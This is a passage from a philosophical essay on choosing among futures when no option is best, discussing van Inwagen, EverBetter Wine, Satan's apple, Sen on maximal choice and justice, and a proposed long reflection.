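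In the most recent reply to Rowe, *Improvable Creations*, van Inwagen (2024) imagines that the Devil visits Susan, a perfect mother. He tells her to set the probability that her son will come to a bad end at any number above zero. Whatever number she picks, she could have picked a lower one. Van Inwagen thinks this is irrelevant to whether she is a perfect mother.

Van Inwagen changes the story to meet the objection that once the risk is tiny, a further reduction is not worth having. The Devil has multiplied the son's risk by some enormous number that he keeps secret, and he will divide the risk by any number Susan names. Since she does not know how large the risk is, a larger number is always worth naming. She has to stop somewhere, and van Inwagen thinks she is still a perfect mother.

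Van Inwagen concludes that whether someone is good depends on what they are like in themselves, not on whether their options include a best one. This seems right, but it does not make every answer equally good. If Susan named 2 when she could as easily have named a trillion, we would suspect that she didn't care much about her son. Van Inwagen can accept this, because her indifference would be part of what she is like in herself.

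The example applies directly to people who choose among futures. So does the Howard-Snyders' point about luck, which is easier to accept for people than for an all-knowing God, because people can't foresee or control everything that follows from their choices. But showing that Susan is not at fault for stopping doesn't help her decide when to stop.

### The wine that improves for ever

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. When should we drink it?

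Suppose the owner decides each year whether to drink the wine or wait another year. Waiting another year is always better than drinking it now, so the owner never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any date. The civilisation that could save its fuel for ever has the same problem.

*Satan, Saint Peter and saint Petersburg* discusses a family of such cases, in which each choice in an infinite sequence seems right but the choices converge on a much worse one. It argues that this closely resembles having intransitive preferences, even though the reasoning behind each choice seems perfectly rational.

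The owner can avoid this result with a different rule. The table compares four rules for two invented wines. After n years, the first wine is worth 100n/(n + 1), which approaches 100, and the second is worth n, which grows without limit.

| Rule | First wine | Second wine |
|---|---|---|
| Wait whenever waiting is better | Never drink it, worth 0 | Never drink it, worth 0 |
| Drink it once it is worth 90 | Year 9, worth 90 | Year 90, worth 90 |
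| Drink it once it is within 1 point of the limit | Year 99, worth 99 | No such year |
| Commit now to drinking it in year 20 | Worth 95.2 | Worth 20 |

The second rule is satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term for people who search through their options and take the first that meets their standard. If searching takes time or effort, this may be a sensible way to do as well as possible. Satisficing is harder to defend when a better option is just as easy to get. If a shop offers two bottles at the same price, one worth 90 today and the other 95, someone whose standard is 90 has no good reason to take the worse one. This objection is weaker for EverBetter Wine, because every date is worse than some other date. But the owner still has to explain why 90 is enough, just as Thor had to decide which worlds to reject.

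The owner could justify the standard by setting it within some margin of the limit, as the planner with the cake could, but only if there is a limit and the owner knows roughly what it is.

*The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Brown and Nagasawa, 2005) gives a case in which a margin makes sense. You are driving towards someone who can't move, and your steering has failed. You are 50 metres away and must brake before you are within 20 metres of them. But the further the car travels, the less likely the brakes are to fail, so whenever you brake, braking slightly later would have been better.

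As an illustration, suppose that at d metres the brakes have a d% chance of failing. Braking immediately, at 50 metres, then has a 50% chance of failure, and braking at 21 metres has a 21% chance. Every distance that leaves room to stop has a chance above 20%, so braking at 21 metres is within one percentage point of the limit. Brown and Nagasawa think it would be absurd to call that choice wrong, but that braking at 50 metres might be wrong because it isn't good enough.

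The fourth rule, committing in advance, is most useful when someone must make many separate decisions. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne present a puzzle called Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave Eden, which would be worse for her than getting no apple. Adding one slice never turns a finite number of slices into an infinite one, so for any given slice, she is better off taking it, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every slice, she takes them all and must leave Eden.

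Eve can avoid this if she can bind herself in advance to taking the first million slices and no more. She would have done slightly better by committing to a million and one, so a commitment guarantees that she stops but doesn't determine where she should stop. A commitment also works only if it is kept. When the owner of the first wine reaches year 20, waiting another year will still look better, and an owner who reconsiders may never drink it.

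Often, though, another factor settles the date. If the owner has a 2% chance of dying each year and gets nothing from the wine after death, the best time to drink the first wine is year 7, and the best time to drink the second is year 49 or 50, which are equally good. A planner should therefore look for such a risk before relying on an arbitrary stopping point. The invented launch model included this kind of risk in the form of other dangers to humanity.

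### Choosing an option that nothing betters

With EverBetter Wine, every option is worse than some other. When options are incomparable, as Observatory and Village are, a planner may have several that no other option is better than. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing one of these "maximal" options from choosing the best option, and argues that rational choice requires only a maximal one.

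Sen illustrates this with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the ass can't compare the haystacks, neither is best, but both are maximal. Starving is not maximal, because eating either haystack is better, but the ass will starve if it insists on choosing the best option.

The philosopher Seamus Bradley illustrates the rule with a choice of holidays. Suppose someone can't rank a scuba trip against a safari, and either trip is better if some money comes with it. If all four options are available, the person may choose either trip with the money, but neither without it. In the same way, a planner may choose either Garden or Academy but must reject Drift and Ruin.

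The rule can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose a planner starts with Observatory+, the slightly improved version of Observatory, and can exchange it for Village. Neither is better, so the rule permits the exchange. It also permits a later exchange of Village for the original Observatory. The planner then has a worse future than the one they started with, although nothing forced either exchange. Committing in advance works better here than it does for the wine, because the planner can decide at the start never to end up with a future worse than one they gave up, and doesn't have to pick an arbitrary stopping point.

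Sen's rule doesn't help with EverBetter Wine, because no date is maximal. The planner therefore needs to know why there is no best future. If it is because some futures are incomparable, choosing a maximal one is enough. If it is because futures improve without end, the planner needs a standard, a margin or a deadline.

### Comparing two societies without a perfect one

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argues that knowing which society is perfect is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two real ones. We can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Knowing what is perfect also doesn't tell us how to rank imperfect societies, because the one that most resembles the perfect society may not be the best of them. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

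We can test both claims on an invented choice between two laws about AI systems that run electricity grids. The first requires controls that let human engineers shut the system down and take over. The second lets companies remove those controls to save money. Under either law, the system fails about once every ten years. A failure causes an hour-long blackout with the controls and a month-long one without them.

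Suppose one legislator's perfect society leaves all work to AI, while another's has no AI at all. They can still agree that the first law is better, because an hour without power is much better than a month. So they do not need to agree on a perfect society, or even believe there is one.

Knowing the perfect society could also mislead the legislators. If the first legislator is right, nobody in the perfect society needs to be able to take over from the AI, and the second law makes their own society more like the perfect one. But the AI in the perfect society never fails, and copying one feature of that society without the others would make things worse.

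Sen's argument helps less when one of the policies might lead to a nearly perfect society. For example, a planner can't choose between the upside-focused and safety-focused options described earlier without some idea of how good eutopia would be. This is consistent with what Sen says, because eutopia is a possible result of these options and not just a standard for judging them. If neither option could lead to eutopia, its value would make no difference to the choice.

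### Keeping options open

Since nobody knows what the best feasible futures are like, some writers recommend preparing for a better decision later. Forethought's Better Futures series advises delaying decisions that would be hard to reverse and making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. For example, a treaty that divides up resources in space could expire after a few decades unless its members renew it.

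Ord and MacAskill have suggested going further with a "long reflection". In Ord's account in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. Waiting would lose some resources, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion each year.

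Waiting to make a permanent choice can be worthwhile even when waiting is risky. Suppose a government must choose between two permanent ways of dividing resources in space. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the government now has a 50% chance of picking the right one. A century of study would raise that chance to 80%, but there is a 10% risk that a dictator takes over in the meantime and leaves a future worth 0. Deciding now has an expected value of 0.5, and waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

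One objection is that this calculation already ranks the futures. If the worse arrangement is worth 0.95 instead of 0, deciding now is worth 0.975 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 0.89. Waiting is worth less because study can prevent only a small mistake, while the risk of dictatorship is the same. The government therefore needs some idea of how much the options differ in value before it can tell whether to keep both open.

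Counting options does not avoid the problem. A policy that keeps a thousand terrible futures possible is not better than one that keeps ten good ones. Some options are worth closing forever. A ban on slavery that expired every thirty years would keep more options open than a permanent ban, but it would be a worse law. To decide which commitments should be temporary, we need to know which futures we want to rule out.

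The objection shows that these proposals need some ranking of futures, but a partial ranking is often enough. Someone can support a permanent ban on slavery and a temporary treaty about space without knowing whether Garden is better than Academy. A partial ranking is less useful when keeping one option open might close off another. For instance, preventing anyone from settling other star systems until humanity has finished reflecting might require a world government powerful enough to make its own rule permanent. A planner would then have to compare the futures that early settlement might close off with those that such a government might.

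A long reflection also needs a way to end. Ord describes its ultimate aim as a final answer about which kind of future is best, but if no future is best, there may be no such answer. If another century of thought would always improve the decision, humanity would be in the same position as the owner of the EverBetter Wine. People could agree in advance to act once a century of debate had changed very little, or once they had found a future that nearly everyone considered good enough. But they would have to choose this stopping rule with only the understanding of value they had before the reflection was finished.
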